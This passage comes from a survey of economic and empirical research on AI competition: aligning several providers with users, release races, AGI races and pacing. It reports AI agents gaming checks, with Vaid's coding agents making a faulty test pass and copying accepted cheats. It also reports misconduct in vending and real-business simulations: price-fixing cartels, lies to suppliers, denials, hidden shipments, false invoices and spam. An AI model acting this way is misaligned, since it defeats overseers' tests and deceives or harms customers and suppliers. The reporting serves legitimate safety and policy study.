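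Collina and colleagues also tested whether a mix of AI models can match a person's views more closely than any single model. In one test, a language model stood in for a human and judged 1,000 ethical scenarios. Up to 100 other models judged the same scenarios using reworded versions of its instructions. The best weighted mix came much closer to the first model's judgements than the best single model did. Mixes also came closer to real people's answers to opinion polls. The poll result is more informative because the first test relied on random differences in wording. Those tend to cancel out when models are combined, but the effects of commercial interests may not.

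### Giving every user the same answer

AI companies serve many users, and may want some users to do well and others to do badly. *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel et al., 2026) extends the model to this case. It compares providers that can set a different policy for each user (e.g. by offering a chatbot that remembers its users) with providers that must use one policy for everyone (e.g. because they release a model that anyone can download).

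With personal policies, every user does nearly as well in every equilibrium as they would with a perfectly aligned provider that knows only what all the providers know. This holds under a condition similar to the one for a single user. Each provider's interests must split into separate parts for separate users, and some mix of the parts that concern each user must match that user's interests.

Under the same condition, a single shared policy can leave every user with no useful information. For example, suppose two shops in different towns need to know whether the summer will be hot before they order stock. The forecast is worth 10 points to each shop. Provider P has invested in shop 1 and in a large competitor of shop 2, so it gains one point for every point shop 1 gains and loses two for every point shop 2 gains. Provider Q has the opposite investments.

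If P gives both shops the forecast, it gets 10 − 20 = −10 points, so it withholds the forecast. Q does too, for the same reason. Neither shop gets a forecast, even though each has a provider that gains when it succeeds. If the providers can answer each shop separately, P tells shop 1 and Q tells shop 2, and both shops order the right stock. This assumes that the shops don't share the forecast with each other.

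A shared policy works under a stronger condition, in which the relevant providers benefit when their users do well and don't want any user to do badly. It also requires other assumptions, such as that providers can reveal everything they know. In survey data with demographic groups as users and language models as providers, Collina and colleagues found that the errors in meeting this stronger condition were about 40% larger than those for the weaker one.

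Personal policies also protect existing users when a new user arrives, because a provider's interest in the new user doesn't affect what it tells the others, whereas with a shared policy one new user can ruin the advice for everyone. But personal answers are harder for outsiders to compare, and a user who doesn't notice that a provider has given someone else better advice may not think of leaving.

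### What the judge can check

These results don't contradict the *Moloch's Bargain* experiment, because the judges have different information. The simulated buyers compared two messages and couldn't check either. The doctor knows how each provider's advice relates to the truth, perhaps from following up several hundred patients. A misleading provider gains little by sounding convincing, because the doctor allows for its bias.

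The rewards differ too. El and Zou trained their models to be chosen, while the providers in the drug example care about what the doctor prescribes. A provider that wants people to take drug B can sometimes gain from telling the truth about it, but a model rewarded only for being chosen gains from the truth only when the audience can recognise it.

In the earlier sales example, a pitch with a false claim won 60% of the time when buyers saw only the pitch. If buyers chose after using the product, a false pitch might win only 40% of the time. The same training would then reduce the share of false pitches from 2% to about 0.2% in ten rounds.

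Companies partly choose which of these situations they train for. Clicks and purchases are available immediately, while returns and complaints take weeks, and some hidden faults take years to appear. A company that trains on clicks teaches its model to please people who haven't yet tried the product, even if they later discover its faults.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

Automated tests check much of the work AI agents do, and these tests can be wrong. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied what happens when a cheat passes such a test and other agents see it. The 17 experiments involved 20,111 agents, about four fifths of them running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. The agents were teammates and gained nothing by beating each other, so the study isn't direct evidence about rivalry, but rival firms also watch what succeeds and copy it.

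Each agent had to solve a programming problem in which one test expected a wrong answer, so correct code would fail that test. The instructions prohibited code aimed at particular tests and required agents to report a task they couldn't complete. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass, for example by having the program return the wrong answer for that one input.

Only 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. Vaid then placed agents in teams with a shared record of each teammate's code and whether the tests had accepted it. In the first round, when the record was still empty, 33% cheated. A further experiment traced the increase to one sentence in the instructions stating that the system would accept code that passed the visible tests. In later rounds, 94% of the agents that saw an accepted cheat cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

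Rejecting cheats helped, but many agents still cheated. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them in the record still cheated. In another, adding a note that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%.

Vaid suggests two explanations. Agents may treat acceptance as permission, which would explain why the label made such a difference. The record also shows them a method that works on a problem where every honest solution fails. That would explain why many copied a rejected cheat. A market could have the same problem if a fine against one company also showed its rivals how the trick worked.

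The cheating also spread when the system had accepted nothing. Vaid built networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the code of six neighbours, and planted one agent that always cheated. The share of cheating agents rose from 11% in the next round to 30% three rounds later. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the others.

Warnings from honest agents worked best before the system had accepted a cheat. After a warning, 20% of agents copied a cheat that had no label in the record, but 82% copied one labelled as accepted. In teams where one of six teammates had cheated and the record had no labels, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, compared with 12 after one warning and 2 after two. Vaid recommends that systems accept work only after it has passed hidden tests.

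The cheating habit did not always last. After copying or seeing an accepted cheat, agents cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents that had seen an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39%. In the large networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second problem.

The results differed greatly between models. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid notes that another study found that an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than a GPT model did, so the ranking of models may depend on the setting. All the tasks were programming problems with one faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments.

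### Models that run competing shops

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems by having them run businesses, has made models compete more directly. Its *Vending-Bench 2* describes a single-player test in which a model gets $500 and one simulated year to make money from a vending machine by finding suppliers, setting prices and answering customers' complaints. In the Arena version, several models run machines at the same location and can email, pay and trade with each other.

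Some models agreed to fix prices instead of competing. In early 2026, according to Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits*, Claude Opus 4.6 organised a cartel that raised the price of bottled water to $3. The model also sent its competitors to expensive suppliers and later denied doing so.

Such agreements didn't always last. Inc. Russia reports that in a July contest, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol persuaded its rivals not to sell drinks for less than $2.15 a bottle, which they bought for $1.50. Sol then charged $2.14. Claude Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight, so it cut its price to $2.14 too, and Sol complained to the simulated management that Claude had broken the agreement.

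The incentive to break the agreement was strong. If three machines share the customers equally at $2.15, each earns about 22 cents per customer who visits the site. A machine that charges a cent less and attracts all the customers earns 64 cents per customer. Once the others match the price, they all earn slightly less than before and customers save a cent. Honesty between competitors therefore isn't always good for the public.

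TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Opus 5 broke 11 such truces, compared with two for the GPT model and one for Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. Opus 5 recognised that price fixing could violate the Sherman Act, a US competition law, but later proposed similar deals. It paid customers only $8.54 in refunds over six Arena runs. According to TechFeed, GPT-5.6 Sol finished the July contest with about $7,400, Opus 5 with about $7,000 and Kimi K3 with about $3,200.

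Nobody enforced rules in these contests. The management accepted complaints but never acted on them, so a model that broke a promise or ignored a refund request risked little beyond retaliation from its rivals. The models also knew they were in a simulation. Inc. Russia reports that the researchers regard the results as observations and don't think they are enough to rank models by trustworthiness.

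In September, Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reported that none of these three newer models colluded in four Arena games. Opus 5 had proposed or joined cartels in all six of its games, while Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it each time. GPT-6 Sol won three of the four games and finished with an average of $10,530, compared with $8,094 for Opus 5.5 and $7,930 for Grok 4.7.

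However, all three models lied to suppliers. Andon Labs counted a false statement as a lie only if the model could see the true figure or its reasoning showed that it had made the number up. In one run, Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 for a can of soda but told another supplier that it paid $1.00, and that supplier matched the invented price. GPT-6 Sol kept goods it hadn't paid for, and Grok 4.7 wrote in its notes that it should hide duplicate shipments.

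Opus 5.5 told that lie in a single-player run, with no rival. A profit target was enough to produce it, so the contests don't show how much of the dishonesty comes from competition. The supplier had no way to check the price, which put it in the same position as the simulated buyers in *Moloch's Bargain*.

Honest models did not consistently earn less. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes a model that behaved better than its predecessors and made less money, but GPT-6 Astra, which never lied, had the best single-player result in September, with an average of $15,515. Newer models also didn't always behave better. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Fable 5, which came after Opus 4.8, started price collusion in the Arena and formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of other business simulations. The task stayed much the same, so these differences probably come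 more from how the developers trained each model than from the market it was placed in.

Tests with real money have mostly shown that running a business is still difficult for AI agents. In *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), Bottleneck Labs gave each of seven models $300, a computer and instructions to make as much money as possible. They earned nothing in 72 hours. Qwen 3.8 invoiced strangers for more than $12,000 for work it hadn't done, and Bottleneck Labs cancelled the invoices. Grok 4.5 collected the addresses of about 780 job seekers and sent them spam. The models weren't competing for the same customers, so this misconduct, too, arose without direct rivalry.

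In December 2026 Andon Labs published a similar test with stricter rules. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that three models each started five businesses with $1,000 apiece. The rules banned unsolicited messages and required easy refunds. All 15 businesses lost money. One of Claude Fable 5.2's businesses, Santa Picked Up, made four sales and lost $177, according to Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*.

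GPT-6.2 Astra spent little on advertising, sold nothing, and came first with an average loss of $89 per business. A company that used this score to choose or train its agents would reward them for doing very little, at least until the test ran long enough for some businesses to make a profit.

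## The race to release first

The driving-software firms knew how much cutting their tests would increase accidents, but a company that has just finished an AI system often doesn't know whether the system is dangerous. It can release the system now and find out from its customers, or keep testing while a rival takes the market. Choi and colleagues model this decision for two competing firms.

### Release now or keep testing

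The model has two periods, say this year and next, which count equally here. Each firm has a finished system that is unsafe with probability λ. A safe system earns 1 unit of profit a year for a firm that has the market to itself. An unsafe system causes an accident in the year of its release, and the firm pays damages of *L*. After a year on the market, everyone knows whether the system is safe, and the firm withdraws it if it isn't.

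A firm that waits can spend this year on a beta test, a trial before public release. The test detects an unsafe system with probability β and never flags a safe one, so a system that passes is more likely to be safe but could still be unsafe.

A firm with no rival releases now only if

1 − λ − λ*L* + λ(1 − β)*L* > 0.

The first three terms are the expected profit from this year's sales. The last is the money the firm saves next year because real customers find faults this year that the test would have missed.

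Suppose a safe system earns the firm $100 million a year, an unsafe one costs it $100 million, λ is 58% and β is 90%. Releasing now would lose an average of $16 million this year, and the better information is worth only $5.8 million, so the firm waits. A race to the bottom, as Choi and colleagues define it, requires that this year's sales lose money on average. λ has to be high to meet that requirement here because the damages are only as large as a year's profit. If the damages were 99 times a year's profit, any risk above 1% would meet it.

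Now add a rival. The correlation ρ runs from 0, when the safety of one system reveals nothing about the other, to 1, when both are safe or both are unsafe. The probabilities are

- *p* = (1 − λ)² + ρλ(1 − λ) that both systems are safe,
- *q* = (1 − ρ)λ(1 − λ) that only A's is safe, and the same that only B's is,
- *r* = λ² + ρλ(1 − λ) that both are unsafe.

Firms that sell in the same year split the market and the damages. If only one firm releases this year and its system is safe, it keeps a share *k* of the market when the other firm enters next year. The first-mover advantage is the amount by which *k* exceeds one half. The table shows A's expected profit over both years, in $ million, with *k* at 90% and *L* at 1.

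| Who releases this year | A's expected profit | Similar systems (ρ = 0.8) | Unrelated systems (ρ = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | *p* + 1.5*q* − λ/2 | 15.4 | 25.2 |
| Only A | (1 + *k*)*p* + (1 + β + (1 − β)*k*)*q* − λ | 22.2 | 24.0 |
| Only B | (1 − *k*)(*p* − (1 − β)*q*) + the larger of 0 and *q* − (1 − β)*r* | 3.7 | 22.5 |
| Neither | *p*/2 + β*q* − (1 − β²)*r*/2 | 17.9 | 27.5 |

The second row shows how the formulas work. When the systems are similar, both are safe in 37.1% of cases, and A then earns $100 million this year and $90 million next year. In another 4.9% of cases, only A's system is safe, and A earns about $199 million because the test usually keeps B out. Together, these outcomes add $80.2 million to A's expected earnings. Subtracting expected damages of $58 million leaves $22.2 million.

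If the two firms' systems are similar, A earns more by releasing early than by waiting, whatever B does. If B waits, A earns $22.2 million by releasing and $17.9 million by waiting. If B releases, A earns $15.4 million by releasing and $3.7 million by waiting. Both firms therefore release early and earn $15.4 million each, although they would have earned $17.9 million each if both had tested first.

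A better test can create this race. If the test caught only 80% of unsafe systems, waiting together would be worth $12.9 million to each firm, and releasing early would maximize their joint profit. At 90%, joint profit is higher if both wait, but each firm still wants to release before the other.

### Similar systems and the fear of missing out

The conditions are simplest when the test is perfect. Being first then has an expected value of *p*(*k* − ½), because a head start helps only if the rival's system is also safe. Otherwise the test keeps the rival off the market. The firm weighs this gain against the expected loss from this year's sales, λ*L* − (1 − λ).

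If the gain exceeds the loss, both firms release early, whatever each expects the other to do. If the gain is less than half the loss, both wait. Between these limits there are two equilibria, one in which both release early and one in which both wait.

Similar technology raises *p*, which makes early release more attractive. In the worked case, going from unrelated to similar systems raises the chance that both are safe from 17.6% to 37.1%, and the gain from $7.1 million to $14.9 million. That is still slightly less than the $16 million loss, but early release becomes the better choice because a firm that waits may still pay for faults that the imperfect test misses. Choi and colleagues think AI systems are becoming more alike because developers adapt so many of them from a few general-purpose models.

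The last column of the table shows the case with two equilibria. If B waits, A does better by waiting too, earning $27.5 million instead of $24.0 million. But if B releases, A earns $25.2 million by releasing and $22.5 million by waiting. Choi and colleagues describe the equilibrium where both firms release as a race driven by fear of missing out. Each firm releases only because it expects the other to, and both earn $2.3 million less than if they had both waited.

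A has more reason to release if B does, because the firms would split this year's expected loss and A would avoid starting next year with a small share of the market. This is another stag hunt, so A's best choice depends on what it expects B to do. A should release if it thinks B is more than about 57% likely to release. A rumour about B's plans could be enough to start the race, and a credible promise to wait could prevent it. Such a promise would be useless with the similar systems.

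The model leaves out price cuts. When Choi and colleagues let competition reduce profits slightly, cases like the one with similar systems became more common.

### What happens as the risk rises

Which mistake rivals are likely to make depends on how dangerous their systems are. The table applies the paper's conditions with *L* = 1 and assumes that when there are two equilibria, firms settle on the one that gives them the higher payoff.

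| Market share the early firm keeps | Both may release too early | Too few may release early | Nobody releases early |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | risk of 50–55% | 55–73% | above 73% |
| 90% | risk of 50–64% | 64–73% | above 73% |

Below 50%, both firms release immediately, which also maximises their combined profit. The two middle columns show where a mistake is possible. Whether the firms make it also depends on how good the test is and how similar the systems are. The fear of missing out can still cause a race at risk levels where the usual mistake is to wait.

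Firms wait too long when each hopes to learn from the other's accident. Suppose both systems run on the same underlying model, so either both are safe or both are unsafe. The risk is 60%, the test catches 75% of unsafe systems, and the early firm keeps 60% of the market. If both release, each earns $10 million. If one releases alone, it earns $4 million, while the other enters only if nothing goes wrong and earns $16 million without taking any risk. Each firm does better by waiting whatever the other does, so both wait and each earns $6.9 million instead of $10 million.

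Similarity therefore makes a head start more valuable, but it also makes a rival's release more informative. The head start matters more than this free information if the early firm keeps most of the market, but not otherwise.

A standoff can make the firms wait longer than is good for them, but if accidents do enough harm to other people, society is better off when neither firm releases early. Above 73%, the firms would wait even if they decided together. They still release next year if their systems pass the test, provided the test is good enough to make this worthwhile.

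### How much a head start is worth in AI

Choi and colleagues give several reasons to expect a large first-mover advantage. Users' questions and corrections supply training data, which improves the system and attracts more users. A developer can use its best model to help build the next one, which matters most in the race for capability. Customers who have built their work around one system find it hard to switch. As the most advanced models get more expensive, the market can support fewer developers. The data advantage may be smaller if rivals can get similar data or if additional data soon stops helping.

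Leads in AI have been short so far. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, studied OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can buy access to hundreds of models. The leading model usually kept its lead for only a few months, and Anthropic, Google and xAI each held the largest share at some point in 2025.

Yet customers seldom switch providers. *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* (2026) reports that only 11% of teams did so in a year, while the share of enterprises using at least three model families rose from 68% to 81%. According to MIT FutureTech's *What Model Releases Do and Don't Tell Us*, most of the demand for new models doesn't come from rival developers' users. Firms seem to add suppliers more readily than they replace them. Even firms with several suppliers may rely mainly on one, since Demirer and colleagues found that most firms with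 more than one model put over 90% of their use on a single model.

Consumers seem less attached to any one assistant. In *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a survey with a rather tech-savvy sample, 82.4% of 170 active users had two or more AI assistants. People who already have more than one can switch by opening another app.

Being first to release may also matter less than being first to do a job well. *State of AI* (2026), another study of OpenRouter, found that most users soon abandoned a model, but that some early groups kept using it for a long time. It attributes this to the model being the first to solve a problem those users had. A rushed system that doesn't work would therefore gain little from an early release, but the finding is less reassuring about a system that works well and is dangerous to other people.

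Price can overcome these habits. The startup Lindy reportedly moved all its traffic from Anthropic's Claude to the much cheaper DeepSeek. But *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) cites 2025 data in which models with private weights handled about 80% of the text on OpenRouter, although they cost around six times as much as open ones and performed only slightly better.

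None of these studies measures *k*, and the 90% in the worked case is probably too high for most AI products. With the similar systems, *k* must be above about 78% for early release to be the better choice whatever the rival does. Between 58% and 78%, there are two equilibria, and the firms race only if each expects the other to. The leading model changes often, so the fear that a rival will release first may be the more realistic explanation of a rushed release.

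### How much of the harm the firm should pay for

Like the repair startup, a firm that pays for only part of the harm it causes has too little reason to be careful. But a firm also receives only part of the benefit of a good product, because customers usually value it at more than they pay. The difference is called consumer surplus. Choi and colleagues show that a firm without rivals chooses the socially best release date when

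external harm ÷ liability = consumer surplus ÷ profit.

Suppose an unsafe system does $900 million of harm, and a safe one brings $10 million in profit and $20 million in consumer surplus. Consumer surplus is twice the profit, so external harm, the part the firm doesn't pay for, should be twice the liability. The firm should pay $300 million, which leaves $600 million of external harm.

This falls short of full liability because the firm gets only a third of the benefit. If the risk is 2% and the firm has one year to sell the system, society gains 0.98 × 30 − 0.02 × 900 = $11.4 million on average from a release. A firm that had to pay the full $900 million would expect to lose $8.2 million and would not release the system. With liability of $300 million, it expects to earn $3.8 million, a third of society's gain, so it wants to release whenever a release would benefit society on average.

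The rule concerns only the timing of a release. The victims would still be $600 million short of full compensation, so someone who thinks firms owe that regardless of incentives would reject the rule. Courts would also have to estimate the consumer surplus of a new product and the cost of a disaster that hasn't happened.

Even perfectly set liability doesn't stop the race. It aligns the firms' joint interest with society's, but each firm can still gain at the other's expense by releasing first. In the worked case with similar systems, suppose a safe system brings $200 million a year in consumer surplus and an unsafe one does $300 million of harm. The $100 million liability is then exactly right. Society gains about $107 million if both firms wait and $93 million if both release early, so waiting is best for society as well as for the firms jointly. But the firms' own payoffs are still those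 in the table, so both release early.

Higher liability could stop them. At about $141 million, each firm would do better to wait, whatever the other did. But a firm with no rival would then delay some systems that society would want released immediately. The best level of liability depends on how strong the race is, which a court would struggle to judge.

### When a release cannot be undone

All these results assume that a firm can withdraw an unsafe system after a year and that the harm then stops. If the firm can't withdraw it, early release is much less appealing, because the firm gains little from learning that the system is dangerous if it can't act on that knowledge.

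If an unsafe system does another year of harm after its withdrawal, the firms' choice depends on who pays for that harm. If each firm had to pay damages again for the second year, releasing early together would lose each of them $16 million in the worked case, and both would wait. If the firms pay nothing for it, their payoffs don't change, so they still race. Society then loses $81 million from early release instead of gaining $93 million, while waiting is still worth about $76 million to it.

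One remedy that Choi and colleagues suggest is public support for models with open weights. These models reduce the first-mover advantage by giving customers cheap alternatives, but once people have downloaded the weights, the company can't withdraw the model, as it could if the model ran only on its own computers.

Switching costs create a similar problem. Customers who can't easily switch to a rival also can't easily give up a dangerous system, so a large first-mover advantage may come with harm that is difficult to undo. Acemoglu and Lensman's *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024) gives the example of language models in secondary schools, which may be impossible to remove even if they turn out to harm learning.

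Acemoglu and Lensman model a whole economy that can adopt a new technology one sector at a time. Some sectors that have adopted it can't go back after a disaster. People learn about the danger as time passes, however widely they use the technology, so waiting gives them information and limits the damage. In one example, the chance of a disaster is 20%, half of the sectors using the technology would be stuck with it, and the damage in each sector is one to five times its output. The best path then reaches full adoption in about 40 years if the technology adds 0.6 percentage points to annual growth, and in almost 60 years if it adds 1.8 points, because misuse of the more productive technology does more damage. Firms adopt too fast in this model because they bear only part of that damage.

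In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, Gans (2024) questions the assumption that people can learn about the danger simply by waiting. Some harms appear only when many people use a system. A laboratory test may show that a social media algorithm works as designed, but not how it changes the behaviour of millions of users. If people can learn about a harm only from real use, delaying release does not help them discover it.

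An invented example in Gans's framework shows how the best way to adopt an AI system depends on how people learn about its damage and whether they can stop using it. Full use of the system brings a benefit of 1 in each of two periods. There is a 35% chance that it also does damage of 3 in each period, so one period of full use loses 0.05 on average. If the damage shows up only in real use and people can stop, they should adopt the system everywhere at once, because the small expected loss now gives them a 65% chance of safe benefits later. If they can't stop, they should begin with slightly less than half of the possible uses and expand only if nothing goes wrong. If a laboratory could detect the damage reliably, they should wait for its results.

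Whether to learn about a harm through early use therefore depends on the harm. Early use is a reasonable way to find out whether a chatbot annoys customers, because the company can fix it the next day. But laboratories can and should test a model's ability to help people build weapons before they release it, because one success could do permanent damage. The model by Choi and colleagues fits the chatbot case better, although they wrote it with catastrophes in mind.

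A developer can also release a system to some people before others. Gans (2026), in *Staged Access and Liability for Dual-Use Artificial Intelligence*, analyses a period of limited access from which attackers are excluded. If the period is long enough, full liability can be best, because it gives those with access a stronger incentive to prepare while attackers are shut out. But a long period also keeps a useful system from everyone else, and when they would lose a lot by waiting, a shorter period with partial liability can be better. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, would have a regulator decide whether a system needs a restricted trial first, and then use the results to approve or withdraw it. If it applied to both firms, a mandatory trial would also reduce the fear of missing out, since neither could take the other's customers during the trial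 period.

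## The race to build the most capable system

The firms in the release race had already finished their systems. Frontier AI companies also compete to develop the most capable system first, and a disaster during development could put them all out of business.

Economists have long studied patent races, in which several firms work on the same invention and only the first to finish gets the patent. The losers waste their research budgets. In an AI race, the losers may also suffer a disaster that the winner causes.

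### Knowing how close a rival is

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman built the first formal model of an AI race in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. A team's performance is its capability minus its safety level, so a team with a capability of 1.8 and a safety level of 0.5 performs at 1.3. The team with the highest performance wins. If the winner's safety level is 0.5, its system has a 50% chance of causing a disaster.

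When two teams know each other's capability and each would find losing as bad as a disaster, the team that is behind gives up all safety for a chance of winning. To stay ahead, the leader must then keep its safety level no higher than its lead. With a lead of 0.3, its safety level is 0.3 and the risk of disaster is 70%. If the teams are almost level, the risk is close to 100%. Armstrong and colleagues found that bitter rivals take more risk when they know more about each other's capability, which suggests that secrecy could make a race safer.

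*Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022) shows that this result depends on the extreme assumption that the slightest lead settles the race. In the paper's model, chance also affects who wins. Firms that learn they are close still cut safety to get ahead, but firms that learn they are far apart compete less, because cutting safety would rarely change who wins. Secrecy is safer when a small lead is nearly decisive, but when chance matters more, it is often safer for all firms to know where the others stand.

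Armstrong and colleagues also assumed that only the winner can cause a disaster. Emery and colleagues let the loser's system cause one too, and found that the risk rose as overall safety depended more on the loser. Firms that are behind cut safety the most, and each firm relies on the other to be careful.

It isn't obvious which case fits AI. The lead among AI models has changed hands every few months, so a small lead doesn't seem to decide much. But these frequent changes also mean the leading companies are close together, and it is close rivals that become more reckless when they learn how close they are.

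### Racing for a prize that isn't worth winning

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) study firms racing towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people at a wide range of mental work. Each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. When the industry's resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes into speed, and AGI is more likely to end in disaster. Above a critical number of firms, they all race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value.

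In an example with invented numbers, AGI is worth $60 billion to the firm that builds it first, and a disaster costs every firm $100 billion, including those that stayed out of the race. If two firms race, the risk of disaster is 35%. The winner's expected payoff is 0.65 × 60 − 0.35 × 100 = $4 billion, so AGI is barely worth having.

A third firm would raise the risk to 40%, because all three would put more into speed. Even the winner would then lose an average of $4 billion (0.6 × 60 − 0.4 × 100 = −4). The third firm still joins, because it would suffer from any disaster the other two cause and so would lose an average of $35 billion by staying out. If it joins, it has a one in three chance of winning and loses an average of $28 billion. All three would be better off if nobody built AGI, but none of them can bring that about by staying out. If staying out protected a firm from the disaster,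 the third firm would stay out.

In an article from UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the authors work, Dziuda gives the same explanation for why firms would race at a loss. The article suggests this could be why some AI executives call for regulation while investing billions in development. A rule that applied to every firm would relieve each of them of the pressure to keep up.

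Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI closer. It can also reduce the risk if the number of firms is below the critical number, because firms spend part of the extra resources on safety, but above that number it increases the risk. Limiting computing power could therefore increase the risk in an industry with only two or three serious competitors.

### Racing and pacing

Several heads of AI companies called for pacing AI development in 2026. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh ask when two companies would pace themselves voluntarily. Each company chooses a speed between 0, a pause, and 1, full speed. A safety threshold, representing progress in safety research, advances at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1. There is no risk until the more capable company passes the threshold. After that, a disaster that would end both companies' profits has a yearly rate of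 λ, called the hazard.

A company's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at the smaller rate β with its rival's. If both race, their profits grow at α − β a year. If both follow the safety threshold, profits grow at only *g*(α − β). With a discount rate of *r*, and starting level with each other and with the threshold, each company's future is worth

1/(*r* − *g*(α − β)) if both pace, and

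1/(*r* − (α − β) + λ) if both race,

in multiples of its current yearly profit. The second formula applies when the hazard is constant above the threshold. Racing brings faster growth, but the hazard reduces the value of future profits just as a higher discount rate would. Pacing is at least as good for both companies when λ is at least (1 − *g*)(α − β).

Suppose safety research moves at half the top speed of capabilities (*g* = 0.5), profits grow by 4% a year when both companies race (α − β = 0.04) and *r* is 0.10. The cutoff is a hazard of 0.02, or about 2% a year. Pacing is worth 12.5 times current profit, while racing is worth 14.3 times at a hazard of 0.01 and 11.1 times at 0.03.

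At a hazard of 0.01, the two companies would choose racing over pacing even if they could sign a binding contract. In that case the problem is the external harm that neither company counts, rather than the rivalry between them.

At a hazard of 0.03, both companies prefer pacing, and each has a reason to keep pacing as long as it can see what the other does. If one speeds up, the other sees this at once and races too, so the first company gains no lead and the value of its future falls from 12.5 to 11.1. Fudenberg and Koh call the threat to race forever after any breach a grim trigger.

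But racing can also be an equilibrium at this hazard. If a company is level with a rival that never slows down, it cannot reduce the risk by slowing down, because the risk depends on whichever company is ahead. A company in the lead could reduce the risk by staying at the safety threshold while its rival caught up, but it would give up (1 − *g*)α a year in growth. If α is 0.10 and β is 0.06, that is 0.05, so the leader keeps racing at any hazard below 0.05. If both companies paced, together they would give up only 0.02 in growth, since most of what one gains from speed comes from the other.

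Between 0.02 and 0.05, the companies may either pace or race, as in the stag hunt between the driving-software firms. Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain. If *g* rose to 0.75, the cutoffs would fall to 0.01 and 0.025, because the companies would give up less growth by pacing.

Companies can also pause too late for it to be worthwhile. Systems that are already past the safety threshold stay dangerous during a pause, so the companies would run the risk without getting the growth. At a hazard of 0.03, the formulas imply that both companies do better to keep racing if safety research would need more than about 2.6 years to catch up. Fudenberg and Koh assume that the hazard never rises at an increasing rate as capabilities get further ahead of safety. If it did, even a late pause might be worthwhile.

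### Progress that rivals cannot see

A company's best internal AI system may be well ahead of the one it sells. In an extension of their model, Fudenberg and Koh assume that new capabilities stay hidden for a fixed time and affect profits and risk only once the company deploys them. A company can then race in secret and build a lead before its rival responds. The table shows the longest delay at which pacing still holds, calculated from their formula with *g* = 0.5 and *r* = 0.10.

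| Hazard | Weak rivalry (α = 0.10, β = 0.06) | Strong rivalry (α = 0.50, β = 0.46) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.022 | 10 months | 6 weeks |
| 0.03 | 4.8 years | 6 months |

Pacing together is worth 12.5 times current profit in all four cases, so the companies have the same incentive to reach an agreement in both columns. The columns differ in how much a company can take from its rival with a secret lead. When rivalry is strong, a few months of hidden progress are enough to make cheating profitable. An outside evaluator that tracks internal models, as METR has begun to do, could shorten the delay in detecting cheating. If the hazard is at least (1 − *g*)α, the companies can keep pacing however long detection takes, because racing is too dangerous even for a company with a lead.

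The extension probably understates the problem, because a hidden model that a company uses for its own research could cause a disaster before anyone outside the company knows the model exists.

Seeing a rival's progress helps less if neither company trusts the other. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models companies that can stop developing but can't start again. Only further development is dangerous, so the risk ends when both have stopped. If each sees immediately when the other stops, they stop at a predictable point. Suppose another year of progress raises a company's profit by 10% if its rival is level with it, and by 6% if its rival never started. If the yearly risk starts at zero and rises by 2 percentage points a year, the more capable company stops between the third and the fifth year. After five years, a company that stops can count on its rival to stop too, because going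 on alone is no longer worth the risk.

If companies take too long to learn that a rival has stopped, both may race until there is a disaster. With a shorter delay, they always stop eventually, but each would rather stop second, so they go further than they would with no delay.

Suppose each company also fears that its rival is reckless and will never stop. With little trust, they race to disaster in every equilibrium. With moderate trust, they may stop at once or race to disaster. With a lot of trust, two sensible companies are very unlikely to race forever. Faster monitoring can make things worse at moderate levels of trust. A company that would learn within days that its rival had stopped loses little by waiting for the rival to stop first, and if both wait, neither stops. Even faster monitoring removes this problem, because a company that stops can then expect its rival to follow almost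 immediately.

### How much of the race comes from the prize

A company may race because it wants its profits sooner, because it ignores the risk to its rivals, or because it wants to beat them. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much each reason contributes to racing. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models three companies during takeoff, here meaning the period between AI that automates machine learning engineering and AI that outperforms the best human experts in every field. Each company decides what share of its computing power to spend on making its AI more capable, and slower progress leaves more time for safety research.

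If there is no disaster, every company keeps its business and one also wins the commercial lead. A company that finishes a year before a rival is 2.5 times as likely as that rival to win it.

Gan asks how much a month's delay must reduce the risk before a company accepts it. Risk here means cumulative hazard, which for small values is nearly the same as the probability of disaster. With *N* companies, a monthly discount rate *r*, a sensitivity κ of the prize to being early, and a prize that makes up a share π of what is at stake, the answer is

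*Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π.

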